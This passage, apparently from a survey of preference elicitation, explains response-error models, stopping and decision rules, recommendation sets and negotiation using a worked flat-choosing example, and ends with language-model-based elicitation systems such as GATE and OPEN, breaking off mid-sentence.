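- *Probit*: she picks x over y with probability Φ([u(x) − u(y)]/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the noise level.

The logistic and probit models behave almost alike, and both suit respondents who find close comparisons hard. A model with a constant error rate suits respondents who make slips, such as pressing the wrong button.

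Take the flats with a uniform prior and a constant error rate of 10%. If the respondent says "C" to "B or C?", the probability that w is below 1/3 is

(0.9 · 1/3) / (0.9 · 1/3 + 0.1 · 2/3) = 0.818.

The average weight is then 0.818 · 1/6 + 0.182 · 2/3 = 0.258. At that weight D is worth 7.45 and C 7.42, so the system recommends D, although she has just chosen C over B and nobody has asked her about D. D is safer because it is less bad than C if her answer was wrong. If she says "C" again, and errors in the two answers are independent, the probability that her answer is right rises to 0.976 and the average weight falls to 0.179. C is then worth 8.21 and D 7.93, so the system recommends C.

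The logistic model leads to a different recommendation after the first answer. With s = 1, about 11% of answers to this question would be wrong, and the probability that w is below 1/3 is 0.83, almost the same as before. But the average weight is only 0.20, and the system recommends C. Under the logistic model, someone who wrongly chooses C probably has a weight just above 1/3, while under the constant-error model she could just as easily have a weight of 1. So a system that estimates the error rate correctly can still make the wrong recommendation if it is wrong about which errors are likely.

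### Repeated and redundant questions

Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. For ten questions, this raises the chance that all ten final answers are right from 35% to 75%, but it requires asking 20 more questions.

A system with a response model can check answers more selectively, because it can calculate whether repeating a question is worth more than asking a new one. After the answer "C over B", with a 10% error rate, repeating the question has an expected value of 0.461, compared with 0.458 for asking "B or D?" and 0.392 for asking "A or D?". If the system had treated the first answer as certain, all three questions would be worth nothing, because it could already infer their answers.

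These figures assume independent errors. A respondent with a false belief about flat B would give the same answer if the question were repeated, and the belief could also affect the answer to "B or D?". But "A or D?" involves neither of the flats in the first question, so it is a better check on this kind of mistake, and its expected value is only slightly lower. With a single respondent, asking redundant questions is therefore usually better than repeating the same one.

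### Slack and limits on the number of errors

A system that keeps a feasible utility set can loosen the constraints instead. Vayanos and colleagues interpret "x over y" as

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −ε,

where ε is the slack for that answer, and the slacks for all K questions may add up to no more than Γ. With a slack of 1, "C over B" means that w is at most 5/12 instead of 1/3. A respondent with w = 0.4 who chose C by mistake would stay in the set, but one with w = 0.7 would need a slack of 4.4.

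To choose Γ, they suggest assuming that each option's utility has a random normal error with standard deviation σ. To make the slack sufficient with probability q, they set Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2q − 1), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. The formula lets positive and negative errors cancel, but slacks are never negative, so they can only add up. This makes little difference with ten questions. With 100 questions between options whose true utilities differ by σ, and independent errors, about 24 answers would be wrong and would need a total slack of about 24σ. For q = 0.9, the formula gives only 18σ.

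Bertsimas and O'Hair, by contrast, limit the number of wrong answers but not their size. Suppose the respondent with w = 0.7 says she prefers C to B, then D to C, then A to C. No weight fits all three answers. If the system allows one wrong answer, the weight could be between 0.25 and 1/3 (if the third answer was wrong) or above 0.5 (if the first was). The system then recommends B, her favourite, with a max regret of 2.

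Vayanos and colleagues prefer slack because it excludes implausibly large errors, and so leaves a smaller set. It also keeps the set in one piece, which makes the optimisation easier. But slack works badly for slips. In the example, a total slack of 2 leaves only w = 0.5 in the set, which still excludes the respondent's true weight.

Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, use a total slack to handle errors in evaluating options and a limit on the number of mistakes to handle wrong responses. They add a third remedy for respondents who misperceive the outcomes. If someone could misjudge each outcome by up to a known amount, the system assumes that she saw the chosen option at its best and the rejected one at its worst, and keeps every utility function that could explain her choice. This allowance applies in full to every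 question, whereas the slack is shared across all of them.

When answers conflict, the system can also look for *maximal coherent subsets*, as Adam and Destercke (2022) do. These are groups of consistent answers to which no other answer can be added without a contradiction. In the example, they are "C over B" with "D over C", and "D over C" with "A over C". The system doesn't need to know in advance which answers are unreliable. Finding all the groups is hard in general because N answers have 2^N subsets, but ten answers have only 1,024, which a computer can check quickly. The system could then show the respondent the conflicting answers and ask which one she wants to change. Destercke (2026) lists such a critical dialogue with the user as one use of a detected inconsistency.

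### Degrees of possibility

Adam and Destercke's possibilistic method keeps minimax regret but allows answers to be uncertain. Each answer "x over y" has a degree of certainty α between 0 and 1. Utility functions that fit the answer get a *possibility* of 1, and the others get 1 − α. The system can combine answers by multiplying each function's possibilities or taking the lowest. If α is 1 for every answer, any function that contradicts an answer gets 0, which leaves the ordinary feasible utility set.

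Suppose α is 0.7 and the respondent with w = 0.7 mistakenly says "C over B". Weights below 1/3 then have a possibility of 1, and higher weights have a possibility of 0.3. The system calculates each flat's max regret over the weights below 1/3 and again over all weights, then adds 0.7 times the first result to 0.3 times the second.

| Flat | Max regret if w is below 1/3 | Max regret over all weights | Average |
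|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.33 | 10 | 3.23 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 2.8 |

The system recommends D for now, as the constant-error model did. By the same kind of averaging, D's strongest rival is B, so the next question is "B or D?". The respondent chooses B, which requires a weight above 0.375. No weight now has a possibility above 0.3. The shortfall from 1, here 0.7, is the *degree of inconsistency*. The system has detected the inconsistency after two questions, without a special strategy for finding mistakes.

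The posterior doesn't show such warnings because Bayesian systems rescale it to add up to 1 after every answer, so Adam and Destercke argue that these systems miss them. But a Bayesian system can also record Pr(r), the probability of each answer before it arrived. Under the constant-error model, "B" had a probability of only 24%, and a series of such unlikely answers would also be a warning.

If the answers are consistent and correct, the averaged regret is at least as high as the ordinary max regret, so it is still an upper limit on the respondent's loss. However, it falls more slowly as α decreases, so the system needs more questions to reach a given guarantee. If answers conflict, the averaged regret is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit on the loss.

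Adam and Destercke tested the method in 200 simulations with 30 options, four criteria and at most 15 questions. The simulated respondent answered at random 30% of the time, so about 15% of the answers were wrong. The system stopped as soon as it detected an inconsistency. With α = 1, which treats the answers as certain, it never detected one, and the respondent's average loss was 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was 0.081 with α = 0.9, 0.044 with α = 0.7 and 0.043 with α = 0.5. Choosing α too low therefore did little harm, but α = 1 more than doubled the loss compared with 0.7 or 0.5. The experiment did not include a Bayesian system, so it doesn't show which approach handles errors better.

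An earlier method by Guillot and Destercke used belief functions, which assign degrees of support to sets of utility functions. Combining answers creates many overlapping sets, each needing its own regret calculation. With possibility theory, every set is contained in the next, so the system does fewer calculations and can reuse some of the results.

A high degree of inconsistency may also mean that the utility model is wrong. In another experiment, the system assumed a weighted sum while some respondents judged each option mainly by its worst score. Inconsistency rose clearly for these respondents, but much more slowly for those whose preferences were close to a weighted sum. The degree of inconsistency alone doesn't show whether the respondent is careless or the model is unsuitable. *Handling inconsistency caused by a inadequate preferential model choice* examines what happens if the system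 switches to another model during the session.

### Confidence ratings

Respondents often know which of their answers are doubtful. Suppose that those who say they are sure are wrong 2% of the time and those who say they are unsure are wrong 30% of the time. With a uniform prior and constant error rates, if a respondent says she is sure she prefers flat C to flat B, the system recommends C. If she says she is unsure, it recommends B, the flat she just rejected, because her answer is too weak to outweigh the prior.

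*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings to personalise the vibrations of a game controller. Thirteen participants each compared 40 pairs of vibrations and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. In the system's probit model, the rating determined the noise level, which ranged from 9 for "very unsure" to 0.01 for "very sure". If two vibrations differ by one unit of utility, the chance of choosing the better one is 54% at a rating of 1, 72% at 3 and practically 100% at 5, ignoring a small amount of extra noise in the model. The system therefore treats a very confident answer almost as a hard constraint, and a confident mistake does nearly as much damage as it would without a response model.

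After the 40 comparisons, the system correctly predicted 48 of 52 choices (92.3%) in a short test with four choices per participant. These choices were fairly easy. One was between the vibrations with the highest and lowest predicted utility, and another was a repeat with the positions swapped. The study had no group without confidence ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings helped.

The researchers chose comparisons over numerical ratings partly because people lack a stable internal scale. A vibration that gets a 5 early in the session may get a 3 later, after the participant has felt a wider range. But confidence scores are also numerical ratings and could drift in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed conversion from confidence to noise may not suit everyone and suggest calibrating it for each person.

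None of these remedies works for every kind of error.

| Source of the error | Effect of repeating the question | More useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as a wrong click | Usually reveals it | Constant-error model, or a limit on the number of wrong answers |
| Two options of nearly equal value | Either answer may come up | Logistic or probit model, slack, confidence ratings |
| A false belief about one option | Same wrong answer | Questions about other options |
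| Distorted probabilities | Same bias | Questions without lotteries, or in which the distortion cancels out |
| Preferences formed during questioning | Depends on how the system asks | Several procedures, with a range instead of a single value |

### People who depart from expected utility

Many people don't value lotteries by expected utility, as the standard gamble assumes. In *cumulative prospect theory*, a descriptive theory of choice under risk, people replace each probability p with a decision weight g(p). A common formula for gains is

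g(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, a typical value, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 75% chance as about 64%. Suppose a respondent with w = 0.65 must choose between flat A and a lottery with a 75% chance of a perfect flat and a 25% chance of the worst possible one. To her, A is worth 6.5 and the lottery only 6.4, so she takes A. The system infers that w is at least 0.75 and recommends A with a max regret of zero, although B is worth 7.3 to her. Her answer was not a slip, so asking again would only reinforce the system's wrong conclusion.

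Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, searched for cases in which ignoring these distortions makes the minimax-regret guarantee fail. He considered choices between two gambles. The first gives the best outcome with probability p and a middling outcome otherwise. The second gives another middling outcome with probability p′ and the worst outcome otherwise. The system asks standard-gamble questions until the answers appear to determine both middling utilities exactly, so it reports zero regret. Hines varied p and p′ from 0.1 to 0.9 and looked for utilities that would make the recommendation wrong.

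He found such utilities for 44% of the pairs of gambles. A pair counted if he found even one such set of utilities, so this is not the share of people who would get a bad recommendation. Exactly 44% of the pairs have p′ greater than p. In the others, the first gamble is at least as good whatever the utilities are, so no mistake is possible. The guarantee could therefore fail for every pair that required any knowledge of the respondent's preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest loss was 0.215 for values of γ within one standard deviation of the average and 0.444 for values within three.

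One solution is to learn the decision weights as well, but Hines reports that the formula above explained only 39% of the variation in how people depart from neutral weighting, so fitting γ would leave much of the distortion in place. Zhang, Delage and Xu avoid a fixed formula by learning the shapes of both the value function and the weighting functions, but this takes dozens of simulated answers. When their system wrongly assumed expected utility, the true value function was outside the feasible set after 40 questions, yet the set was still not empty after 50, so no contradiction revealed the problem.

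Another solution is to ask questions in which the distortion cancels out. The *gamble-tradeoff method*, which Hines reviews, works with outcomes that can vary continuously, such as sums of money:

1. Fix a probability p and two reference amounts, R and a smaller amount r.
2. The first lottery gives the worst outcome with probability p and otherwise R. The second gives y₁ with probability p and otherwise r. Ask the respondent which y₁ would make her indifferent.
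3. Repeat with y₁ in place of the worst outcome and a new amount y₂ in place of y₁.

In both comparisons, the gain from the worst outcome to y₁, or from y₁ to y₂, exactly makes up for getting r instead of R. The probabilities are the same, so their decision weights are too, whatever they may be. It follows that

u(y₁) − u(worst) = u(y₂) − u(y₁).

The steps are equal in utility, and the system can continue until it has a complete scale. But the respondent has to name exact amounts, and the method asks questions to build the scale whether or not they affect the decision. Hines developed the Gamble Equivalence Method to reduce minimax regret efficiently while remaining compatible with prospect theory. He still recommends options by expected utility, because he thinks people should maximise it even if their answers don't. For the flats, a simpler solution is to avoid lotteries and ask the respondent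 to compare options with certain outcomes, including invented options.

### Preferences that depend on the procedure

The remedies so far assume that the respondent has a utility function before the first question. But someone who has never thought about how much quiet she would give up for a shorter commute may form a preference while answering, and different questions could lead her to a different one. Psychologists call preferences formed this way *constructed*.

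The order of questions in a standard gamble can have this effect. In 1998, Lenert and colleagues compared two computer procedures for finding the indifference point. Titration moved the probability in steps in one direction, while ping-pong alternated between high and low probabilities. The measured utilities differed between the two, even though a standard gamble should give the same result with either.

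For example, suppose a respondent can't decide between flat A and a lottery for a perfect flat when the chance of winning is between 60% and 80%, and stays with her previous choice whenever she is unsure. If the system starts at 100% and works down, she keeps choosing the lottery until the chance falls below 60%, so the system sets w to 0.6 and recommends B. If it starts at 0% and works up, she keeps choosing A until the chance exceeds 80%, so the system sets w to 0.8 and recommends A. Each set of answers is internally consistent, and repeating either procedure would give the same result.

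A response model can't correct this, because neither 0.6 nor 0.8 is her true weight with an error added. But the system can search in both directions and treat every weight from 0.6 to 0.8 as possible. Over that range, the maximum regret is 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the system can recommend B without deciding which weight is hers. This takes more questions and helps only if the respondent's preferences vary within limits that the procedures reveal. If one procedure changes her mind, its questions may also influence her answers to the next. Randomizing the order across respondents can show that such effects exist in a group, but not which order gives the right answer for any one person.

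## Stopping, and acting on what is known

A system that allows for wrong answers must still decide when to stop asking questions and what to recommend while the respondent's preferences remain partly unknown.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out, whatever the answers have been. Boutilier and colleagues stop when minimax regret falls below a tolerance, and Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss does. A fourth rule is to stop when no question has an EVOI above the cost of asking it.

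To apply the fourth rule to the flats, suppose that answering each question lowers the respondent's utility by 0.1, as much as a one-percentage-point drop in her chance of getting a perfect flat rather than the worst possible one. Suppose also that all weights are equally likely at first and that she answers correctly.

1. The system asks "B or C?", which has an EVOI of 0.667.
2. If she says C, her weight is below 1/3 and the system recommends C. Even perfect knowledge of her weight would add only 0.042 on average, so no further question is worth 0.1.
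3. If she says B, the system asks "A or B?", which now has an EVOI of 0.375. It then recommends whichever flat she chose. Perfect knowledge would add nothing after "A" and 0.017 after "B".

Two-thirds of respondents get the second question, so the average is 1.67 questions. The table compares this rule with the others. The questions and their order stay the same, except that "C or D?" or "B or D?" is added where a stricter rule requires it.

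| Stopping rule | Average number of questions | Average utility | After question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Budget of one question | 1 | 7.667 | 7.567 |
| EVOI below the cost of 0.1 | 1.67 | 7.917 | 7.75 |
| Expected loss below 0.05 | 1.67 | 7.917 | 7.75 |
| Minimax regret below 0.1 | 2.42 | 7.9375 | 7.696 |

The last rule reaches the highest possible average utility, but the burden of the extra questions outweighs the utility they add. Under the EVOI rule, however, a respondent with a weight close to 1/3 could still lose up to 1/3 by not getting D. The minimax regret rule guarantees that this cannot happen.

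Both tolerance rules share a weakness, because the tolerance does not depend on what another question would cost or how much it would reduce the expected loss. After the answer "C", the expected loss is 0.042, and asking "C or D?" would remove all of it. That question is worth asking if it costs 0.01 but not if it costs 0.1, yet a tolerance of 0.05 stops the system in both cases.

The penalty for asking a question may also vary during the exchange. Chajewska and colleagues suggest a higher penalty for questions near the respondent's indifference point, which are harder to answer, and a lower one for a second question in a row about the same outcome, because she already has it in mind.

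When the system calculates an expected loss from sampled utility functions, the result is an estimate. Chajewska and colleagues decide how many samples they need using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average of random samples can be far from the true average. If losses lie between 0 and 1, 50,000 samples are always enough to estimate the expected loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Fewer are usually enough, since this figure is based on losses that vary as much as possible.

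### When the next question looks worthless

A system that uses EVOI to decide when to stop asking questions can stop too early if it calculates EVOI myopically, because it then ignores how one question can make later questions useful. In the earlier example of a safe option and a risky one with two features, asking about either feature alone was worth 0, but asking about both was worth 0.1.

The expected loss shows when this could be happening, because it equals the gain from perfect knowledge, and no series of questions can gain more than that. If the expected loss is below the cost of the cheapest question, the system can stop without looking further ahead, as it did with the flats. Minimax regret gives a similar test that works for any probability distribution over the feasible set, because the expected loss from the best recommendation never exceeds the minimax regret. The doubtful cases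 are those where the expected loss is above the cost of a question but no single question's EVOI is. The risky option is one of them if questions cost 0.05, since the expected loss is 0.1.

In such cases the system can value several questions together. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, suggest treating every fixed sequence of k questions as one large question. This takes much more computation, since their 258 questions make 66,564 sequences of two. It also overstates the burden on the respondent, because an adaptive system would skip the second question about the risky option whenever the respondent disliked the first feature.

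A different question may solve the problem more easily. If the system asks the respondent to choose between the safe option and the risky one, she picks the risky one with probability 0.25, and this single answer is worth the full 0.1. Myopic selection failed only because the system was limited to questions about features. However, the respondent now has to judge the risky option as a whole.

### Three rules for the final choice

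When the system stops, any of several options may still be the best. Minimax regret and expected utility are two rules for choosing among them. A third, *maximin*, picks the option whose worst possible utility is highest. This is the "pessimistic" option in the optimistic-pessimistic strategy.

Suppose the only information about w is that it is below 1/3. That eliminates flats A and B, and the rules differ on which of the other two to choose.

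| Rule | Flat C | Flat D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret (lowest maximum loss) | 0.33 | 1 | C |
| Expected utility (highest average, all weights equally likely) | 8.33 | 8 | C |
| Maximin (highest minimum utility) | 6.67 | 7 | D |

Maximin protects the respondent against a flat that is bad in absolute terms, while minimax regret protects her against one that is much worse for her than the best available. Expected utility protects her against neither, but gives the best average result if the probabilities are right. It would favour D too if past clients with weights below 1/3 had an average weight above 0.25.

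The choice of D shows what is odd about maximin. Both flats do worst at w = 1/3, where no flat is worth more than 7. So the system guards against a weight for which it can't do much, and gives up as much as 1 in value for someone who cares only about nearness (w = 0). Suppose we also learned that such people work late and get 4 less from any flat. The worst case would then be w = 0, where C is worth 6 and D 5, and the system would switch to C. Yet nobody's regret would change, because these people get 4 less from every flat.

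Maximin suits decisions where falling below some level would do serious harm, such as losing one's housing, and where the utility scale measures that level reasonably well. Minimax regret suits a respondent who wants a guarantee but would resent missing a much better option, like the procurement clients who worried about overpaying. Expected utility suits a system with good data on many similar respondents, especially if it makes many small decisions whose gains and losses even out.

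The choice of questions should also depend on the final rule. Vayanos and colleagues found that switching between worst-case utility and worst-case regret changes which questions are best, and the same happens with the flats. Before any answers, B guarantees a utility of 6. Asking "B or D?" raises this guarantee to 6.75 whatever the respondent answers, and no question can raise it further. Asking "A or D?" is best for limiting regret, but leaves the guarantee at 6 if she says D.

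### Options that must be best and options that could be

An option is *necessarily optimal* if it is best under every feasible utility function, and *possibly optimal* if it is best under at least one. A necessarily optimal option has a max regret of zero. It is also the best option under all three rules, so once one exists, the system does not need to choose between the rules.

The same distinction applies to pairs, and *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows how to make it using pairwise regret. If the regret of x against y is zero or less, x is necessarily at least as good as y; otherwise, y could be better. With w below 1/3, the regret of D against B is −0.33, so D is necessarily better than B. The regret of C against D is 0.33 and that of D against C is 1, so either could be better.

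However, comparing options in pairs is not enough to find which are possibly optimal. Suppose a fifth flat, H, scores 5 for quiet and 7 for nearness, so it is worth 7 − 2w. It beats B when w is below 0.25, D when w is above 0.5, C when w is above 0.375, and A when w is below 0.583. H could turn out to be better than any one of the other flats, but no weight makes it the best of all five.

Discarding such an option before making the final choice can be a mistake. If w is between 0 and 0.9, H has a max regret of 3.8, the lowest of the five flats, compared with 4 for B. H is therefore the minimax regret choice. It is certainly not the respondent's favourite, but it is never much worse than the favourite. The system can safely discard H only if the respondent will choose from a list that always contains something at least as good.

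### Offering a short list

The system can offer a *recommendation set*, a short list from which the respondent makes the final choice, instead of a single option. This leaves her to resolve part of the remaining uncertainty. If she picks her favourite from the list, the list's value is the average utility of that favourite. The table gives this value for each pair of flats, with all weights equally likely. It also gives the average utility when the system uses the same pair as a comparison query and can then recommend any flat.

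| Pair | As a short list | As a question |
|---|---|---|
| B, C | 7.667 | 7.667 |
| B, D | 7.563 | 7.656 |
| A, D | 7.531 | 7.531 |
| A, C | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A, B | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| C, D | 6.125 | 7.625 |

The best list is B and C, even though C is worth only 5 on average, while B is worth 7 and D is worth 6. C adds more to the list than D does because it is excellent for the people whom B suits least. C and D would make a terrible list, since both are bad for someone who wants quiet, even though they make a good question.

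One might expect a system to face a choice between showing good options and asking informative questions. But the best pair in the table is the same for both purposes, and has exactly the same value. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that this holds in general when the system maximises expected utility. If the list and the question each contain k options, the best list is also a best question. The argument for correct answers has two steps:

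1. *A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a list.* After the respondent answers, the system could simply recommend the option she chose, which gives the same result as the list. It recommends something else only if that is better on average.
2. *For every question, some list is worth at least as much.* Take the options that the system would recommend after each answer and offer them as a list. The respondent can choose the one that the system would have given her, or one she likes better.

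The best list is worth at least as much as any question (the second step), and using that list as a question loses nothing (the first step), so no question can beat it. The utility function can have almost any form, as long as the form is known and only the weights are uncertain. The result covers only the next question, not a series of questions, and a best question need not be a best list.

The later paper proves the same result for minimax regret. The regret of a list is the most that the respondent could lose because her favourite is not on it. For the flats, the best pair by this measure is A and D, with a regret of 1.5. No comparison can leave a lower worst-case regret. The largest loss is at w = 0.5625, where she likes A and D equally and B would be 1.5 better. The best pair leaves out B even though B is the best single recommendation. The same happens in the paper's own example with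 five items.

Mistakes can change which list is best. Suppose the respondent picks the worse of two flats 10% of the time. The list of B and C is then worth 7.333, while the list of B and D is worth 7.35, because choosing D by mistake does less harm than choosing C. "B or D?" is also the best question and is worth 7.35, so the best list and the best question still have the same value in this example. Viappiani and Boutilier report that their results are robust to constant and logistic errors, and they provide worst-case guarantees.

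Mistakes in choosing can also make a longer list worse than a shorter one. An extra option never lowers a list's value if choices are perfect, but with a 20% error rate, adding A to a list that contains only B lowers the average utility from 7 to 6.75.

If choices are reliable, offering a third flat is useful. Offering A, B and C together is worth 7.917, the same as the two-stage questioning, because the respondent ends up with her favourite of the three flats either way. She makes one choice among three instead of an average of 1.67 choices between two. Adding D would raise the value by only 0.021.

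Long lists are easier to build because an option adds less value the more options the list already contains, a property called submodularity. A system can build the list greedily, adding whichever option raises its value most at each step. This guarantees at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the expected utility of the best list of k options, which is 75% for two options and never less than 63%. The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. For two flats it is 5.75, less than the 7 that B alone is worth. In this example, though, the greedy method adds B, C and A in that order and finds the best list at every size.

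Short lists have another practical advantage because, as Viappiani and Boutilier point out, users can leave at any moment. If the options on the screen are both the next question and a good list, a shopper who loses patience can buy one of them. CritiqueShop, an online shopping tool they describe, shows several products at once and treats each selection as information about the shopper's preferences, but she can also buy the product and stop.

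### Which questions are enough

The same reasoning applies to questions that don't ask for a favourite. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) call a type of question *EVOI-sufficient* if it always includes a question at least as valuable as any other with the same number of answers. They prove that "Which of these k options is best?" is sufficient when the system can ask only one question. A standard gamble or a question about a single attribute may be easier to answer, but if it has two possible answers, it can't be worth more than the best comparison between two available options.

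This is no longer true for a series of questions. Suppose there are four options and the respondent might rank them in any of the 24 orders. Two comparisons can eliminate at most two options, so they cannot always identify her favourite. But two yes-or-no answers are enough if the system first asks whether her favourite is among the first two options or the last two, then asks her to compare the two that remain.

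Cohn and colleagues prove that questions asking which of k groups contains the best option are sufficient for a series of any fixed length. Such questions are unnecessary for the flats, because with one unknown weight, comparing two flats can also show which group contains the favourite. Someone who prefers B to D, for example, must have A or B as her favourite.

The proof also gives a way to plan ahead. A series of n questions with k answers each can distinguish at most k^n cases, so the system finds the best list of k^n options and then uses the questions to divide it. To plan three yes-or-no questions, it finds the best list of eight, asks which group of four contains the respondent's favourite, and uses the other two questions to narrow the four to one.

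This plan avoids the short-sightedness of myopic selection, but its questions can be hard to answer. To say which group contains her favourite, the respondent may have to consider all eight options, unless the groups match familiar categories such as "flats near the park". Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that people would find this difficult and leave the study of mental effort to later work. The method also plans for a fixed number of questions, so it doesn't determine when to stop.

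### Waiting, and options that can be reversed

Sometimes the system can postpone the final decision. Suppose the respondent has said that she prefers B to C. Suppose also that she would learn exactly how much quiet matters to her by visiting the flats next week. Taking B now is worth 7.333 on average. Waiting is worth 7.719 on average if all the flats are still available, so she can gain at most 0.385 by waiting.

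The risk is that someone else takes B. She would then choose among the other flats knowing her weight exactly, and could expect 7.297. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of losing B is above 91%. The threshold is this high because A or D is nearly as good as B once she knows which of them suits her. It would be lower if visiting took a lot of effort or if she might lose several flats at once.

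A reversible option gives the respondent some of the same benefit without the wait. Suppose the system asks no questions and recommends D, with the right to exchange it later for any other flat at a cost of 1. Without that right, D is worth 6 on average and B is worth 7. But anyone with a weight above 0.5 would gain by exchanging D for B or A, so the right raises D's average value to 7.25. D with the right to exchange is therefore better than B without it, if we ignore the time she spends in the wrong flat. With the same right, B would be worth 7.44 and would again be the better choice.

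Even with these benefits, a reversible option can be worse than simply asking. The question "B or C?" gives an average of 7.567 after subtracting 0.1 for asking, more than either exchangeable flat. Reversible options make most sense when the respondent can't answer reliably until she has tried something.

### Negotiating on partial knowledge

In a negotiation, the system can't choose the outcome by itself, because another party has to agree. Baarslag and Kaisers consider a program that makes offers on a user's behalf, for example to trade electricity with her neighbours. It can make a limited number of offers, and if the other side rejects them all, the user gets nothing. If the other side accepts offer x_i with probability α_i, a plan x_1, …, x_D has an expected value of

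Σ α_i · E[u(x_i)] · (1 − α_1) · … · (1 − α_(i−1)), summed over all D offers.

Each offer counts only if the other side has rejected all the earlier ones, so the program should make its chosen offers in order of expected utility, from highest to lowest. It can select them greedily, and Baarslag and Kaisers prove that the greedy method finds the best plan in this setting.

In their example, offer x has a known utility, and offer y could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 with equal probability. The program can ask the user whether y is worth more than 0.75. Suppose x is worth 0.7. Without asking, the program offers y first, since its average is 0.75. If the user says no, the average falls to 0.625 and the program offers x first instead. The EVOI is

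½ · (0.7 − 0.625) · α_x · α_y.

If the other side would accept each offer with probability 0.5, the question is worth only 0.009, because the order of the offers matters only if the other side would accept both. If x were worth less than 0.625, the program would offer y first whatever the answer, and the question would be worth nothing.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the program on three scenarios from a 2012 competition for automated negotiators. They repeated each scenario ten times, with ten rounds per negotiation. The program initially treated all utility levels as equally likely. It could choose from 258 questions, each about whether an outcome was worth more than a given level from 0.1 to 0.9. It asked them one at a time until no question had an EVOI above its cost.

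When a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility, the program did significantly better than one that asked nothing. At higher costs it asked fewer questions, until the two performed alike. Whatever a question cost, the program also beat those that asked a fixed number of questions chosen to split the remaining possibilities evenly. Some of this advantage must come from being able to stop, since the other programs had to ask all their questions even when the cost was prohibitive.

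The simulated user always answered truthfully, and the other side never made offers. It accepted only the offers on a fixed list, and the program knew the probability that each offer was on that list. In a real negotiation, the other side might change its demands in response to the offers, and the program would then also have to learn what the other side wants.

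## Asking in everyday language with a language model

Most of the systems so far use a list of attributes drawn up before the first question. If the list contains only quiet and nearness, no choice of questions will reveal that a respondent wants a balcony. A *language model*, a program such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that has learned from a huge amount of text how to write and respond to text, can ask her what else she wants in a flat. She can reply in her own words, and the program can use her reply even if nobody anticipated it.

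A language model can also roughly predict what people tend to want before it asks any questions, because its training text contains many of their opinions. A system can use these predictions as its prior, or learn a prior from the records of many earlier respondents.

There are two main designs. In one, the language model alone reads the conversation so far, writes the next question and finally predicts what the respondent would choose. In the other, the language model handles the wording, while an explicit probabilistic model picks the questions and updates a posterior. A language model working alone can follow up on anything the respondent mentions, but no calculation shows that its next question is a good one. An explicit model provides that calculation, but it can use only answers that it has a way to represent.

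### Early systems: GATE and OPEN

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested a language model working alone, an approach they call GATE (generative active task elicitation). They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write an open question, a yes-or-no question or an example for the respondent to judge. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases.

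For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering GPT-4's questions. The questions led to better predictions than these paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, on a measure that rewards early improvement. However, the advantage over the other methods was statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Concrete examples can remind people of exceptions like this, which they forget when they state a general rule.

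Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, joined GPT-4 to an explicit model in a system called OPEN. It recommends news articles as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The system gives each feature an unknown weight. The prior for each weight is centred on zero and is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
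3. The system considers options that have two of the ten features each. There are 45 such options and 990 pairs of them, and the system picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question, with an invented example article for each option.
5. The respondent chooses one, and the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule with a Bradley–Terry response model.

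About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of a version in which GPT-4 picked the comparisons. OPEN also did better than a version without GPT-4's wording, which showed people bare lists of features that confused them.

Open-ended questions, however, gave much better results than OPEN's comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions. OPEN did better overall because its own model predicted better from comparisons than GPT-4 did. That model can't read free text, so the free-text answers contained useful information that OPEN couldn't use. The list of features also stays the same once GPT-4 has written it, so if balconies aren't on the list, the system still can't take the user's preferences about them into account.

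*BED-LLM* (2025) argues that OPEN's external linear model suits a well-bounded problem but may be hard to specify when the range of possible preferences is large and complex. The alternative is to take the probabilities from the language model itself. In one version, a language model writes 1,500 short descriptions of imaginary people and estimates how each would answer every possible question. The respondent's answers then make some descriptions more probable than others, and the system picks the next question with the highest expected information gain. This method needs no list of features, but it depends on how well the language model can guess what such people would say.

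### Learning the prior from earlier respondents

People's preferences are correlated, so an answer about one attribute can say something about another. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use this in a system called CAPE, which finds out how someone wants an AI assistant to explain things. The respondent's *preference profile* lists the criteria she cares about, such as formal tone or worked examples, and how much of each she wants. A hidden variable z stands for the kind of person she is. Given z and the task x, the model treats her preferences on different criteria as independent, so the probability of a profile m is

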